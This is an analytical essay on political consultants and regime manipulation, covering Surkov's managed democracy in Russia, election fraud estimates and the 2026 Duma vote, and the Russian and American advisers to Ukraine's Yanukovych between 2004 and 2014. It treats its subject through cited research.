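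Roosevelt did not believe that he had found a method. He writes that he warned Washington never to try this again unless the country's army and people wanted the same thing, and otherwise to send the Marines. The warning had little effect, and the Americans had plenty of practice. The United States Studies Centre's *Rory Cormac's How to Stage a Coup is an entertaining critique* (2022) quotes a count of more than 900 covert actions of all kinds between 1951 and 1975. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, of which 25 (39 per cent) succeeded. In an article two years earlier, using a slightly longer list, she found that nine of 14 sponsored coups had succeeded but only five of 36 attempts to help armed rebels. The Americans did much better when they backed officers who already had troops and colleagues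 than when they had to build a force from outside.

### What planning can and can't do

A careless plot will leak and fail, but there is much less evidence that a superior plan can make up for a weak position. Luttwak understood coups better than Malaparte did, and Singh understood them better than Luttwak, but their expertise is mostly the knowledge that success depends on who the plotter is and what other officers expect of him. A captain can learn this from a book or an AI system, but knowing it does not put him in a stronger position.

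A ruler can also use the same knowledge. Luttwak describes governments that keep several armed forces and several spy services apart, so that no commander can count on the others. This protects the ruler, but forces that are forbidden to talk to each other fight badly in a war. In 1977 South Korea instead merged three military security agencies, at American urging, to deal better with North Korean raids. Two years later an assassin killed President Park Chung-hee. The head of the merged agency, Chun Doo-hwan, took charge of the investigation, arrested the army's chief of staff and later made himself president. Luttwak thinks Chun, a two-star general, could not have done this if the agencies had still been separate.

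## Vladislav Surkov and managed democracy in Russia

In 1999-2000, the circle around Russian president Boris Yeltsin secured the succession for Vladimir Putin without a coup, but partly by changing what powerful people expected, as coup plotters do. Political technologists helped them and stayed on to help run the country. Vladislav Surkov, a Kremlin official, later got most of the credit for the result, which Russians and foreigners called managed democracy: a system in which the authorities hold elections but control who may compete, what voters hear and, where needed, the vote count.

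### A trade from the 1990s

McFaul (2005), in *Political Charades*, recalls starting a discussion group on democratic politics at Moscow State University in 1990. Many participants appear in Andrew Wilson's *Virtual Politics* (2005), a history of how post-Soviet elites faked democracy. One of the group's co-founders, Sergei Markov, became a political technologist.

Political technologists found plenty of work in the 1990s, because parties were weak and rich men would pay to influence elections. Gleb Pavlovsky, a former dissident, ran a consultancy that worked for the Kremlin. Wilson's 2011 article *Political technology* quotes an interview in which Pavlovsky says that campaigners then could not rely on social groups or the state's own officials, so "you drew a picture."

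Surkov had worked in advertising and public relations, much of the time for the banker Mikhail Khodorkovsky. He joined the presidential administration, the president's own staff, in 1999 and was its deputy head until December 2011. Unlike Pavlovsky, a contractor who could only recommend, Surkov could give instructions to party leaders and television executives. His advice is therefore hard to separate from his authority, as with Richelieu.

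### The decoy that won

United Russia, the party that now governs Russia, began as a campaign ploy. In August 1999 Yury Luzhkov, the mayor of Moscow, formed an alliance called Fatherland–All Russia with several powerful governors and Yevgeny Primakov, then the country's most popular politician. Members of Yeltsin's circle feared prosecution if it took power. Hale argues in *The Origins of United Russia and the Putin Presidency* that the governors united because each expected the others to back Primakov, and that the Kremlin set out to destroy that expectation.

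The Kremlin did this partly through a Sunday television show, whose presenter, Sergei Dorenko, accused Luzhkov of offences ranging from corruption to complicity in a murder. Kremlin officials also created a new party, Unity, to take votes from the alliance. Unity won 23 per cent in December, ten points more than Fatherland–All Russia. According to Hale, the party's creators were as shocked as anyone by the result. Unity later became United Russia.

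Putin was polling at 2 per cent when Yeltsin made him prime minister that August. Then bombs destroyed apartment buildings in Moscow and two other cities, Putin sent the army into Chechnya, and he and the party he endorsed became far more popular. Hale thinks chance played a large part in this. Surkov, who had recently arrived, is not on Hale's list of Yeltsin's leading insiders.

Television certainly mattered, but surveys can't show how much. Only 5.6 per cent of people who fully trusted Dorenko's show voted for Fatherland–All Russia, compared with 29.8 per cent of those who completely mistrusted it. But people who already disliked Luzhkov were more likely to trust a show that attacked him.

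*Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, avoids this problem by comparing places that could receive NTV with places that could not. NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and it reached about three-quarters of the population. It had inherited its transmitters from a Soviet educational channel, so whether a town could receive it had little to do with politics, after allowing for differences such as size and wealth. Where people could watch NTV, Unity's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The economists found no such gap between the same places in the 1995 election, before NTV had spread.

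Nine points is a very large effect for a party that won 23 per cent. It measures how much one independent channel helped the opposition, and so how much the Kremlin stood to gain by silencing it. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, a move that depended more on money and compliant courts than on clever scripts.

### Spoilers, youth groups, television and a doctrine

Surkov and his colleagues then created parties to split their opponents. In December 2003 a Moscow Times article described a plan by Surkov and his superior, Alexander Voloshin, to take votes from the Communists with Rodina, a new left-wing nationalist party. The plan was for Rodina to win 5.1 per cent, just over the threshold for seats. It won 9 per cent, and the Communists' share fell to about half its level four years earlier. But Rodina soon turned against the Kremlin, which had to break it up.

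Smaller spoiler parties are less impressive. Wilson thinks tiny "fly" parties made sense in 2007 to keep Yabloko far from the 7 per cent it needed for seats. Yabloko won 1.6 per cent, and his two examples of fly parties won 1.05 and 0.13. Even if all their voters had chosen Yabloko, it would have won less than 3 per cent, so whoever sold the Kremlin those two parties gave it very little protection.

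The loyal youth movement Nashi began in 2005, just after the Orange Revolution, in which Ukrainians overturned a rigged election. Pavlovsky, who had worked for the losing side there, told Wilson that the Kremlin set up such groups so that "what happened in Georgia and Ukraine will not happen here". Nashi filled squares with young people in matching T-shirts, but it faced no real test until December 2011, when tens of thousands protested in Moscow anyway. The protests did not bring down the government, but the police and the elite had stayed loyal, so there is little reason to credit Nashi with the government's survival.

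Journalists and former insiders describe weekly meetings at which Kremlin officials told the heads of the main television channels what to cover and how. Some guests were unwelcome altogether. In 2008 The New York Times reported that one channel had digitally erased the economist Mikhail Delyagin from a talk show after he criticised Putin, though his legs were still visible in one shot.

Surkov himself gave the system a doctrine when he called it a "sovereign democracy" in a speech to United Russia in February 2006. He meant that Russians would decide what sort of democracy they had and foreigners had no right to judge it. A law passed that winter had already given officials more control over groups with foreign money. The phrase entered the party's programme, but Dmitry Medvedev, whom Putin later chose as his successor, criticised it within months, and it fell out of use after Medvedev became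 president. Dropping the phrase did the system no obvious harm. Wilson calls political technology "dry" because it lets a regime change its story whenever it likes.

### What kept Putin popular?

Wilson (2023), in the book chapter *Russia*, says political technology was how the Kremlin won its monopoly of political control, but the economy could instead explain much of that success.

Treisman (2011), in *Presidential Popularity in a Hybrid Regime*, compared presidents' ratings since 1991 with what Russians told pollsters about the economy. Yeltsin's and Putin's ratings both closely followed these opinions, which in turn followed objective economic indicators, so the opinions were not simply a product of television. Treisman found that wars, terrorist attacks and media manipulation also mattered, but that the different economies the two presidents presided over explain well why Putin was popular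 and Yeltsin was not. Putin was also lucky in his timing. In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Treisman credits the recovery after the 1998 financial crisis to outside factors and to reforms made under Yeltsin.

The correlation between economic opinion and Putin's rating from 2000 to 2010 was 0.61, so economic opinion alone accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the rating. Skilled management could explain some of the rest, but much of it may be due to noise and sudden events.

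Treisman (2014), in *Putin's popularity since 2010*, examines how the relationship between approval and the economy then changed. Putin's approval fell from 79 per cent in December 2010 to 63 per cent a year later, while opinions of the economy barely moved. Many commentators attributed the fall to a new "creative class" in the big cities. Treisman measured this class as educated residents of Moscow and St Petersburg who owned a notebook computer, and found too few of them to explain the fall. He found instead that people who thought the economy was doing badly had become less patient. In late 2010, 51 per cent of them approved of the country's leaders, but a year later only 28 per cent did. Treisman calls the data "far from definitive", but if he is right, the technologists could no longer persuade people that better times were coming, even though they still had television.

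The economy doesn't explain the later jumps in Putin's approval rating either. According to Re: Russia, it rose about 20 points, into the 80s, after he annexed Crimea in 2014 and again after he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ratings of every other branch of government jumped too, so people were probably expressing something broader than admiration for Putin.

Some Russians who told pollsters they approved of Putin may just have been afraid to answer honestly. To test this, researchers used list experiments. They showed half the sample a list of politicians and the other half the same list with Putin added, and asked only how many of the politicians each person supported. The difference between the two averages gives an estimate of Putin's support without revealing any one person's view of him. According to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, most of the approval looked sincere in 2015, but repeat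 experiments in 2020 and 2021 left more doubt.

### Counting the false votes

Popularity also can't explain all of United Russia's votes, because some were fraudulent. In December 2011 volunteers from the group Citizen Observer went to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. Researchers, including Konstantin Sonin, co-author of the model of dictators and viziers, had picked the stations at random and kept the list secret until the last moment. Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013) reports that United Russia's share was 10.8 percentage points lower where observers had been sent. The official result for the city was 46.6 per cent, so an honest count would have given the party about 36 per cent at most.

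The estimate is a minimum because it assumes that observers stopped all the cheating, but they reported serious violations at 43 stations and could not get a copy of the official count at 38. The researchers estimate that at least 635,000 votes in Moscow were false. They can't extend the result beyond the city, but United Russia would have lost its majority in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, if its nationwide share had been five points lower.

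In a second experiment at the same election, by contrast, 768 observers randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 cities made little difference to turnout or to United Russia's vote (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson 2016, *Election observer effects*). Officials in those cities may have cheated less than officials in Moscow, but they may equally have cheated in front of the observers or at a later stage of the count. The small effect is therefore poor evidence that the election was clean, but it is a reason not to assume that fraud in the rest of Russia resembled fraud in Moscow.

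Zakharov (2012), in *2011 Russian legislative elections*, cites the physicist Sergei Shpilkin's estimate that 12 million votes nationwide, or 18 per cent of those cast, were fraudulent. United Russia did much better at polling stations with suspiciously high turnout, and Shpilkin treats the surplus as fake. If all 12 million were extra ballots for United Russia, removing them would cut its official share from 49 per cent to about 38. The estimate is probably too high, because some villages may really have had both high turnout and strong support for the party. But much less fraud would still have been enough to create its parliamentary majority.

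Ballot stuffing takes thousands of obedient teachers and local officials, not strategic insight. These people are part of what Russians call administrative resources, the state money, staff, media and officials that help a ruling party win elections. Wilson himself had warned by 2005 that the Kremlin was relying on these resources too much.

### Surkov leaves

Putin moved Surkov out of domestic politics on 27 December 2011, three weeks after that election and during the protests it set off. Vyacheslav Volodin took over, and Sergei Kiriyenko replaced him in 2016. These changes allow something close to a comparison of the same ruler with different advisers, which court history seldom provides. The table gives United Russia's official results, which include fraudulent votes.

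| Duma election | Official in charge | Party-list vote | Seats out of 450 | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Surkov | 38% | 223 | 56% |
| 2007 | Surkov | 64% | 315 | 64% |
| 2011 | Surkov | 49% | 238 | 60% |
| 2016 | Volodin | 54% | 343 | 48% |
| 2021 | Kiriyenko | 50% | 324 | 52% |
| 2026 | Kiriyenko | 57% (early count) | 349 | 59% |

United Russia has won more seats at every election since Surkov left than at any he managed. Much of this is due to a change in the electoral rules. In 2007 and 2011 parties received all their seats in proportion to their national vote, but from 2016 half the members were elected in single-member districts, where the largest party can win nearly every seat if the opposition is divided. In 2016 United Russia won 203 of the 225 districts. Under the old rules, the same national vote would have given it roughly 280 seats instead of 343. Volodin's team probably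 gained more from this reform than Surkov did from most of the parties he invented.

Some things changed when Surkov left. In openDemocracy's *Putin returns, but will Russia revert to ‘virtual democracy’?*, written after Putin's re-election in March 2012, Wilson argues that the Kremlin had always given each election a *dramaturgiia*, or staged drama, such as Putin against the oligarchs. In 2012, he says, it had none. The sociologist Simon Kordonsky told him in an interview that with Surkov gone "the mechanism for creating the drama wasn't there". Nashi faded. Over the next two years the government relied more on prosecuting protesters and on laws against foreign-funded groups.

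Putin won the March 2012 presidential election with 63.6 per cent of the vote, ten weeks after losing Surkov, his supposed stage manager. The Kremlin had approved his opponents, state television stayed loyal, and the same four parties stayed in the Duma. Wilson wrote at the time that Putin had survived but his system had not. He thought a mixture of manipulated and real politics was the most likely outcome, and considered the Russian state too weak for full authoritarianism. Russia instead became much more repressive, and Putin, who is still president, turned out not to need the staged politics.

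Surkov was not solely to blame for the disaster of 2011. Putin and Medvedev had announced that September that they would swap jobs, without giving voters a reason. The election analyst Aleksandr Kynev, whom Wilson cites, adds that the Kremlin had removed several long-serving regional bosses, including Luzhkov, which weakened its hold over about 40 million voters. If he is right, those bosses' local political machines had delivered many of the votes for which technologists took the credit.

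Surkov helped design a system that outlasted his role in it, but he did not design it alone. The Kremlin still licenses its opposition much as he did, and New People, a mildly liberal party founded in 2020, looks like one of his projects. A defender could compare him to Shang Yang, whose system also outlasted its designer, and argue that a good designer makes himself unnecessary. However, Unity was an improvised decoy, Surkov and Voloshin created the spoiler parties together, the regional machines were older than Putin's presidency, and the Kremlin did not need a designer to take over television.

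Surkov's reputation grew partly because it suited other people. The billionaire Mikhail Prokhorov, whom the Kremlin had recruited to lead a liberal party, fell out with the Kremlin in September 2011 and denounced Surkov as a puppet master. This was more flattering to Prokhorov than admitting that he had failed to control his party. Surkov described his role more modestly when he left office, telling the news agency Interfax that he had been among those who helped Putin stabilise the political system.

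### Kiriyenko's machine and the election of 2026

Regimes of this kind need popularity because it makes staying in power easier. Rosenfeld explains in *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* that when their popularity declines, they turn to riskier methods such as fraud and coercion. In the summer of 2026 Russians were tired of the war in Ukraine and worried about prices, and one pollster found that United Russia's rating had fallen from 37 to 33 per cent.

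Kiriyenko's staff responded by putting pressure on people at work. Meduza's *The Kremlin is sending mobilizers to psychology classes to help boost turnout* (2026) describes how they recruited "brigade leaders" at state institutions and loyal companies. Each leader had to make sure that several dozen colleagues voted, and in some regions employees also had to bring up to three relatives or friends. The brigade leaders took courses in psychology, which one deputy governor thought pointless. He worried that careless mobilisers could be delivering votes to the opposition, because when managers brought a hundred people to the polls, perhaps only thirty to fifty of them voted for the authorities.

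The journalist Andrey Pertsev set out the rest of the plan just before the vote, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Putin Has Been a Hindrance, Not a Help* (2026). Kiriyenko needed 300 seats, enough to change the constitution without help from other parties. He had left only sixteen districts to the tame opposition and could expect to win more than 200 of the others. About 40 per cent of the national vote would supply the remaining hundred seats, since parties that miss the threshold lose their share to those that pass it. Those votes would come from people who depended on the state, some of whom feared that the authorities could see how they voted online. Kiriyenko's staff made the campaign as boring as they could so that everyone else would stay at home.

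Pertsev argues that Putin spoiled this plan. At the party's congress in June and afterwards, Putin kept talking about the war and the sacrifices it required, and Kiriyenko, who could remove a rival from the ballot, could not tell him to stop. Putin's remarks drew attention to an election his own staff wanted people to ignore, and reminded voters why they were anxious.

United Russia won 349 of the 450 seats in the 2026 State Duma election, according to Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026). The Communists came second with 37, and Rodina, which had long been under Kremlin control, won one. The courts had removed Yabloko from the ballot before the vote, as Meduza's *Russia held its first State Duma election since the full-scale invasion* (2026) reports.

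The result doesn't refute Pertsev, because a system with this much control can survive many mistakes by its leader. The party won 57 per cent of the vote in the early count on a turnout of 59 per cent, so its votes came to about a third of all registered voters, which is close to its rating in the polls. That is roughly what would happen if nearly all its supporters voted and most other people stayed at home, though fraud could produce the same figures.

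Technologists also compete for work abroad, where the Kremlin doesn't control the vote count. *The Kremlin's New Contractors* (Shekhovtsov 2025) describes businessmen who started influence projects on their own initiative, guessing what the Kremlin might reward. The best known, Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran an internet "troll factory" while his companies received huge state catering contracts. Since 2022 one of the main contractors has been the Social Design Agency, which plants fake news stories in Western countries.

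*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) draws on hacked correspondence between the agency and the presidential administration. The agency kept a folder of press coverage to show the administration. The folder included American politicians' posts repeating a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a yacht, as well as articles debunking the story. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes. The administration would have had trouble seeing this from the folder, because the agency counted even a Western newspaper's exposure of a fake as proof that somebody had noticed it.

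## Viktor Yanukovych's advisers, 2004 to 2014

Russian political technologists had already tried their methods abroad in 2004, when they worked for Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's prime minister. The Kremlin controlled neither the courts nor the police in Ukraine, and Yanukovych lost the presidential election after weeks of mass protest. He then worked with a team of Americans under Paul Manafort, a Republican consultant, and won the presidency in 2010. Few politicians try two such different sets of advisers within six years, so his career looks like a good test of whether the choice of adviser matters.

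### The campaign of 2004

Leonid Kuchma, who had been president for ten years, named Yanukovych his heir in April 2004. According to *From Kuchma to Yushchenko*, he did so after parliament failed to pass constitutional reforms that would have kept him in office. Yanukovych came from Donetsk, an industrial region in the largely Russian-speaking east, and had gone to prison twice as a young man. His opponent, Viktor Yushchenko, was a former prime minister who wanted closer ties with the European Union and drew most of his support from the west and centre.

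Russia's own elections were over, and The Moscow Times' *Russia Sending Political Consultants to Ukraine* reported that consultants had less work at home. Gleb Pavlovsky opened a "Russian Club" in Kyiv, officially for discussing relations between the two countries. Kuchma's chief speechwriter later complained, according to RFE/RL, that Pavlovsky and Marat Gelman, a former Russian television executive, had "made themselves at home" in Ukraine's presidential administration.

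The Russian advisers joined a campaign that Ukrainians were already running. The Jamestown Foundation's *Yanukovych-gate Unfolds After Ukrainian Elections* divides the campaign into four connected parts. Serhiy Tihipko, the head of the central bank, led the respectable official campaign. Andriy Klyuyev, a deputy prime minister, led a "shadow" campaign that moved money past the legal spending limit and directed officials and the media. The other two parts were a group of decoy candidates and the Russian advisers.

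The campaign influenced broadcasters through *temnyky*, daily instructions to television stations on which subjects to cover and how. Stations were routinely advised to ignore or condemn the opposition. Jamestown Foundation's *Russians Run Censorship Of Ukrainian Media* traces the practice to links between Pavlovsky's foundation and the party of Viktor Medvedchuk, Kuchma's chief of staff. But the notes first appeared in 2002, so the Russians who arrived in 2004 found the system already in place.

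The ballot listed 26 candidates, including the decoys. Some decoys attacked Yushchenko, and others embarrassed him by posing as extreme nationalists who supported him. Every candidate could also nominate members of the election commissions, so each decoy gave Yanukovych more allies among the people counting the votes.

Other messages set the east against the west. Euromaidan Press' *End of an era*, an obituary of Pavlovsky, credits him with a map of "three Ukraines", which purported to show that Yushchenko's side saw the west as first class, the centre as second and the east as third. Such a message can raise turnout in a candidate's own region, but it makes the other regions harder to win, and the east and south did not have enough voters to elect a president alone.

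The campaign had some success. Surveys in April gave Yanukovych a personal rating of 10 to 15 per cent, and he won 39 per cent in the first round on 31 October, less than a point behind Yushchenko. He probably owed much of this support to being the government's candidate. The economy grew by about 12 per cent that year, and his government raised pensions sharply in September.

### The falsified run-off

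The two men met in a run-off on 21 November, and the election commission declared Yanukovych the winner by just under three points, or about 870,000 votes. This result depended on falsification, which is different from the technologists' attempts to influence voters.

Election observers found several kinds of irregularity. According to Slate's *How to Rig a Ukrainian Election* (2004), voters added to the rolls at the last minute cast about 5 per cent of all votes, mostly in the east. Mobile ballot boxes, meant for people who can't leave home, collected about 4 per cent of votes in most regions but twice that in the east. According to the Jamestown Foundation, turnout rose by 19 per cent in Donetsk between the two rounds, compared with 3 per cent in Lviv, a Yushchenko stronghold.

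The most direct evidence came from Ukraine's security service, whose officers had recorded hundreds of telephone calls at the shadow headquarters. On election night, three days before the official result, one speaker said they had agreed on a lead of 3 to 3.5 points. The recordings also revealed that local results passed through a "transit server" in the presidential administration so that somebody could alter them before they reached the central commission.

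Estimating the size of the fraud takes statistics. In *The Forensics of Election Fraud*, Myagkov, Ordeshook and Shakin look for patterns that honest voting is unlikely to produce. Suppose a candidate has half the support in a group of similar districts. In a district where 100 more people vote, he should get about 50 more votes. If he gets all 100, someone may have stuffed the ballot boxes. If he gets more than 100 while his rival loses votes, someone may also have moved votes from the rival to him. Districts are never exactly alike, so the method also needs evidence from other elections and from the places themselves. At a Wilson Center seminar, Ordeshook compared the method to detective work and said that no single piece of data settles the case.

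Myagkov and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 3 million votes in the run-off were false. If all of them were extra votes for Yanukovych, Yushchenko won by more than 600,000 votes even at the lowest estimate. The December rerun is a rough check. Yanukovych received 2.2 million fewer votes than in November, close to the middle of the estimated range, although some of that drop must have come from real supporters who stayed at home or changed their minds.

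### Why the false result did not last

Two exit polls had shown Yushchenko ahead, one by 11 points and the other by almost four, so his supporters had an immediate reason to reject the official count. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the centre of Kyiv, many wearing orange, his campaign colour. The protests became known as the Orange Revolution.

The state then divided, and someone in the security service gave the recordings to Yushchenko's team within days of the vote. Journalists refused to keep reading out slanted news, and on 25 November the sign-language interpreter on the state channel ignored her script and told deaf viewers that the results were false. The Supreme Court accepted the recordings as evidence, annulled the run-off on 3 December and ordered a new one. On 26 December Yushchenko won by 52 per cent to 44.

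RFE/RL collected the technologists' explanations that winter. Pavlovsky insisted that Yanukovych had really won in November. Sergei Markov complained that they had only three months with him, and Pavlovsky thought they should have started 12 to 18 months before the vote. Gelman called the candidate's criminal record a "brick wall". Markov also said that the West had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in Ukraine, while Russia had spent only millions.

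Some of these excuses are weak. The Kremlin had created Unity in about three months in 1999, and Ukrainians elected Yanukovych in 2010 despite the same criminal record. Whatever the West spent in 2004, his side controlled most of national television and the whole government.

Pavlovsky's other, better explanation was that his side had prepared for an election while the opposition was preparing to take power in the streets, and that he had no authority to make his Ukrainian partners prepare for that. In Russia the technologists' clients could rely on the courts and police to obey, but in Ukraine some did not. The methods may therefore have depended on control over these institutions, which consultants could not bring with them. But Pavlovsky had an interest in sounding powerless. He told the Russian news site Gazeta.ru that he had worked in Ukraine only as a go-between, not as a spin doctor.

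The winning side also had a consultant, the American Dick Morris. He said his main contribution was to recommend holding exit polls and publishing the results immediately, so that people would come out to celebrate and the authorities would face an angry crowd if they cheated. Exit polls did matter, but Ukrainian pollsters had run them at earlier elections and hardly needed Morris to suggest them.

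The technologists' methods probably made the protests larger. Two years of *temnyky* had given journalists a grievance, and messages about second- and third-class regions gave people in Kyiv and the west more reason to fear a Yanukovych presidency. But Russia had much the same methods and more fraud, without any comparable protest. Myagkov and colleagues find more than 10 million suspect votes in Putin's 2004 re-election. Putin was popular enough to win anyway, whereas in Ukraine the fraud changed the winner, and the people it cheated had a leader and an organisation. The false count was therefore the main cause of the protests, and most of the people identified on the recordings were Ukrainian officials rather than Russian advisers.

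Boris Nemtsov, a Russian liberal politician, thought people blamed bad consultants and Western plots to avoid a simpler explanation, that Ukrainians were tired of Kuchma's regime. The vote fits his explanation well, since a government candidate should have had an easy election with the economy booming.

### Manafort's makeover

Rinat Akhmetov, a steel magnate from Donetsk and the richest man in Ukraine, had paid for much of Yanukovych's party, the Party of Regions. In 2005 he turned to Manafort, whose other main client in the region was the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska. A U.S. Department of Justice report describes the work for Deripaska as aimed mainly at installing governments that would help his business. Akhmetov wanted Yanukovych to use Americans, while others in the party preferred to keep the Russians, according to *Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's top adviser, and his ties to pro-Russian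 politicians* (Kharchenko, 2016). Pavlovsky told Kharchenko that it had suited the defeated team to find someone to blame.

Manafort began with polling. ProPublica's *Let's Recall What Exactly Paul Manafort and Rudy Giuliani Were Doing* describes a memo in which he told the oligarch Akhmetov that many voters linked the party with corruption and thought of it as the "party of oligarchs". The remedy was to test new messages in polls and make everyone repeat them, rather than to remove the oligarchs. Stylists and consultants worked on Yanukovych's appearance. DW's *Yanukovych aide works for Trump* recalls that he also began to speak Ukrainian in public and that his speeches became shorter and more convincing.

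The party also presented itself as a defender of honest elections. Its American consultants ran a "Ukraine Election Integrity Project" to train campaign workers. U.S. Embassy Kyiv's *Manafort on Election Problems* (2006) records Manafort's visit to the American ambassador in March 2006, when he warned that faulty voter lists might disenfranchise hundreds of thousands of people. The lists did have problems, and the complaint let a party with a reputation for fraud appear as a possible victim of it.

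The consultants could give Yanukovych a better message, but they could not make the whole party follow it, and the party kept some of its old practices. In another cable that month, U.S. Embassy Kyiv noted that local party leaders in Crimea had persuaded a court to shut down a television station, and that the party's campaign chairman had published a tirade against American interference. The official who had overseen the false count in 2004 was number 27 on the party's list for parliament. The consultants told the embassy that the national party had not authorised the action in Crimea.

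The Party of Regions came first in March 2006 with about a third of the vote, and Yanukovych became prime minister again that August. The election result is weak evidence for Manafort's influence, because the party had led the polls since the previous September, when the winners of the Orange Revolution quarrelled and Yushchenko dismissed his prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko. U.S. Embassy Kyiv's *Ukraine* (2006), the cable that called Manafort's work an "extreme makeover", dates the lead to that split. Even after finishing first, Yanukovych returned to office only because the Socialists deserted the Orange parties during the coalition talks.

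### Who won the election of 2010?

In February 2010 Yanukovych beat Tymoshenko in the presidential run-off. Manafort's team by then included Tad Devine, a Democratic consultant who worked on speeches and advertising, and the pollster Tony Fabrizio. At Manafort's trial in 2018, Devine testified that he had earned $500,000 for the campaign and another $100,000 after the victory, according to Talking Points Memo's *Mueller Team Calls Dem Consultant Tad Devine As First Witness*.

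A Ukrainian analyst told Kharchenko that Manafort "played a decisive role" in the victory. The official results suggest some caution:

| Run-off | Yanukovych | Opponent | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 (annulled) | 15.1 million (49.5%) | Yushchenko, 14.2 million (46.6%) | 81% |
| December 2004 | 12.8 million (44.2%) | Yushchenko, 15.1 million (52.0%) | 77% |
| February 2010 | 12.5 million (49.0%) | Tymoshenko, 11.6 million (45.5%) | 69% |

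After five years of Manafort's advice, Yanukovych won the 2010 runoff with about 370,000 fewer votes than he had received when he lost the repeat runoff in 2004. His opponent, Tymoshenko, received 3.5 million fewer than Yushchenko had in 2004. She would have become president if she had won a little over a quarter of those 3.5 million votes.

The regional figures are more favourable to Manafort. Way (2010), in *The Ukrainian Election*, found that Yanukovych won 25 per cent more votes in central Ukraine than in 2004 and 50 per cent more in the west, where a calmer Yanukovych who spoke Ukrainian might well have alarmed people less. But he started from a low base there, and in the east he kept only 86 per cent of his earlier vote. Some of the eastern votes may have been fraudulent even in December 2004, so he may have lost fewer real supporters than the figures imply.

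The recession offers a simpler explanation for his gains. Ukraine's economy shrank 15 per cent in 2009 while Tymoshenko was prime minister. Copsey and Shapovalova, in *Europe and the Ukrainian Presidential Election of 2010*, cite a poll in which 47 per cent of people blamed Yushchenko for the economic troubles and 22 per cent blamed her. Yanukovych, in opposition, could avoid most of the blame. Way thinks Tymoshenko did remarkably well for an incumbent in such conditions. If so, Yanukovych did rather badly for a challenger, and a less tainted candidate might have won easily without expensive advisers.

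Yushchenko and Tymoshenko had also spent most of five years fighting each other. Yushchenko ran against her in the first round and won about 5 per cent. In the run-off, 4.4 per cent of voters chose "against all candidates", more than the gap between the two finalists. According to earlier polls, people in the west and centre were the most likely to do this.

Voters also did not seem to have been persuaded that Yanukovych had changed. *The Election of a Kleptocrat* reports a survey on the eve of the vote in which Ukrainians rated his qualities and policies only slightly above Tymoshenko's. In *The “Orange Princess” Runs for President*, Hrycak used exit polls and found that his support among women had fallen substantially since 2004. She attributes his victory to the many men who had voted for Yushchenko but would not vote for Tymoshenko, which she considers gender bias. These men may also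 have blamed Tymoshenko for the recession because she was prime minister at the time, whereas Yushchenko had run from opposition in 2004.

Yanukovych's 2010 victory owed a great deal to his existing base. Even in defeat in 2004, with no significant help from Manafort, he had won 44 per cent of the vote, mostly in the east and south. Herron's *How Viktor Yanukovych Won* examined the two usual accounts of the 2010 election, that fraud was too small to decide the result and that the vote followed the familiar regional divide. *Yanukovych's Year* (2011), Herron's own summary of the article, reports evidence for both.

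Manafort may still have been decisive. The final margin was about 890,000 votes, so Tymoshenko would have won if about 445,000 of Yanukovych's voters, fewer than 2 per cent of those who voted, had switched to her. Better speeches and fewer blunders could plausibly have won Yanukovych that many votes. But a slightly milder recession or a truce between Tymoshenko and Yushchenko could plausibly have moved as many to her, and many factors can each be decisive in a close election.

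The comparison is a poor test of the two teams because too much else changed. In 2004 Yanukovych was the heir of an unpopular president, and by 2010 he was the leader of the opposition. The economy had gone from boom to slump. Manafort also had years to work with him, rather than the months Pavlovsky's team had. Finally, Yanukovych changed advisers straight after a disaster, as politicians usually do, and a candidate who has just had an unusually bad result will often do better next time whoever advises him.

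The comparison is more informative about the Russians than about the Americans. In 2004 the technologists had money, television and a growing economy, and still could not win Yanukovych an honest majority. Manafort's methods did not provoke a revolution in 2010, but nobody tested them under the same conditions, because Yanukovych's rivals controlled the state and he could win without fraud.

### Keeping power

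Once in office, Yanukovych won over enough individual members of parliament to form a majority, and the Constitutional Court restored presidential powers that the 2004 settlement had removed. In 2011 a court sent Tymoshenko to prison. Her imprisonment made it harder to promote Ukraine in the West, which was now a large part of Manafort's job.

Much of that job was secret. In 2018 Manafort pleaded guilty to U.S. Department of Justice charges that included unregistered lobbying in the United States for Yanukovych, his government and his party. One aim was to prevent American sanctions. According to Kyiv Post's *Mueller*, he also paid at least €2 million to a group of former senior European politicians, known privately as the "Hapsburg group", to speak up for Ukraine while appearing independent. Washington did not impose sanctions during Yanukovych's first years in power, but it might not have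 done so even without the lobbying. No record shows that the lobbying changed a particular decision.

Manafort's closest assistant in Kyiv was Konstantin Kilimnik. The fifth volume of the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2020 report on Russian interference calls him a Russian intelligence officer and an integral part of Manafort's operations. But the committee did not obtain his messages. *Leaked emails of Trump-linked ‘Russian spy’ Kilimnik reveal full story* (Stack, 2020) draws on hundreds of them and describes how Manafort and Kilimnik built private channels to the European Union to move Yanukovych towards the West. Both accounts could be true, since an intelligence officer may do his employer's work while reporting on it to someone else. But the emails suggest that Manafort's team was pulling Yanukovych away from Moscow on the main question of policy.

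In November 2013 Yanukovych refused to sign an association agreement with the European Union that his own government had negotiated. He was under pressure from Russia, which had restricted Ukrainian exports and soon offered $15 billion in loans. A few hundred people protested at first. The crowds grew much larger after riot police beat students in central Kyiv on 30 November, and grew again after parliament passed laws against protest in January. Dozens of people died in shooting between 18 and 20 February 2014. The police then withdrew from the city centre, many of his party's deputies deserted him, and he fled, eventually to Russia.

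If Stack's account is right, it is unfair to blame the advisers for the decision that led to Yanukovych's fall, because he rejected the course they preferred. But the account also suggests that even after nearly nine years, Manafort had little influence once Russia could offer Yanukovych more than Manafort could. In 2016 Manafort told Fox News that his role had been to help bring Ukraine into Europe, and that "we succeeded". Ukraine did sign the agreement in 2014, but under new leaders, after Yanukovych had fled.

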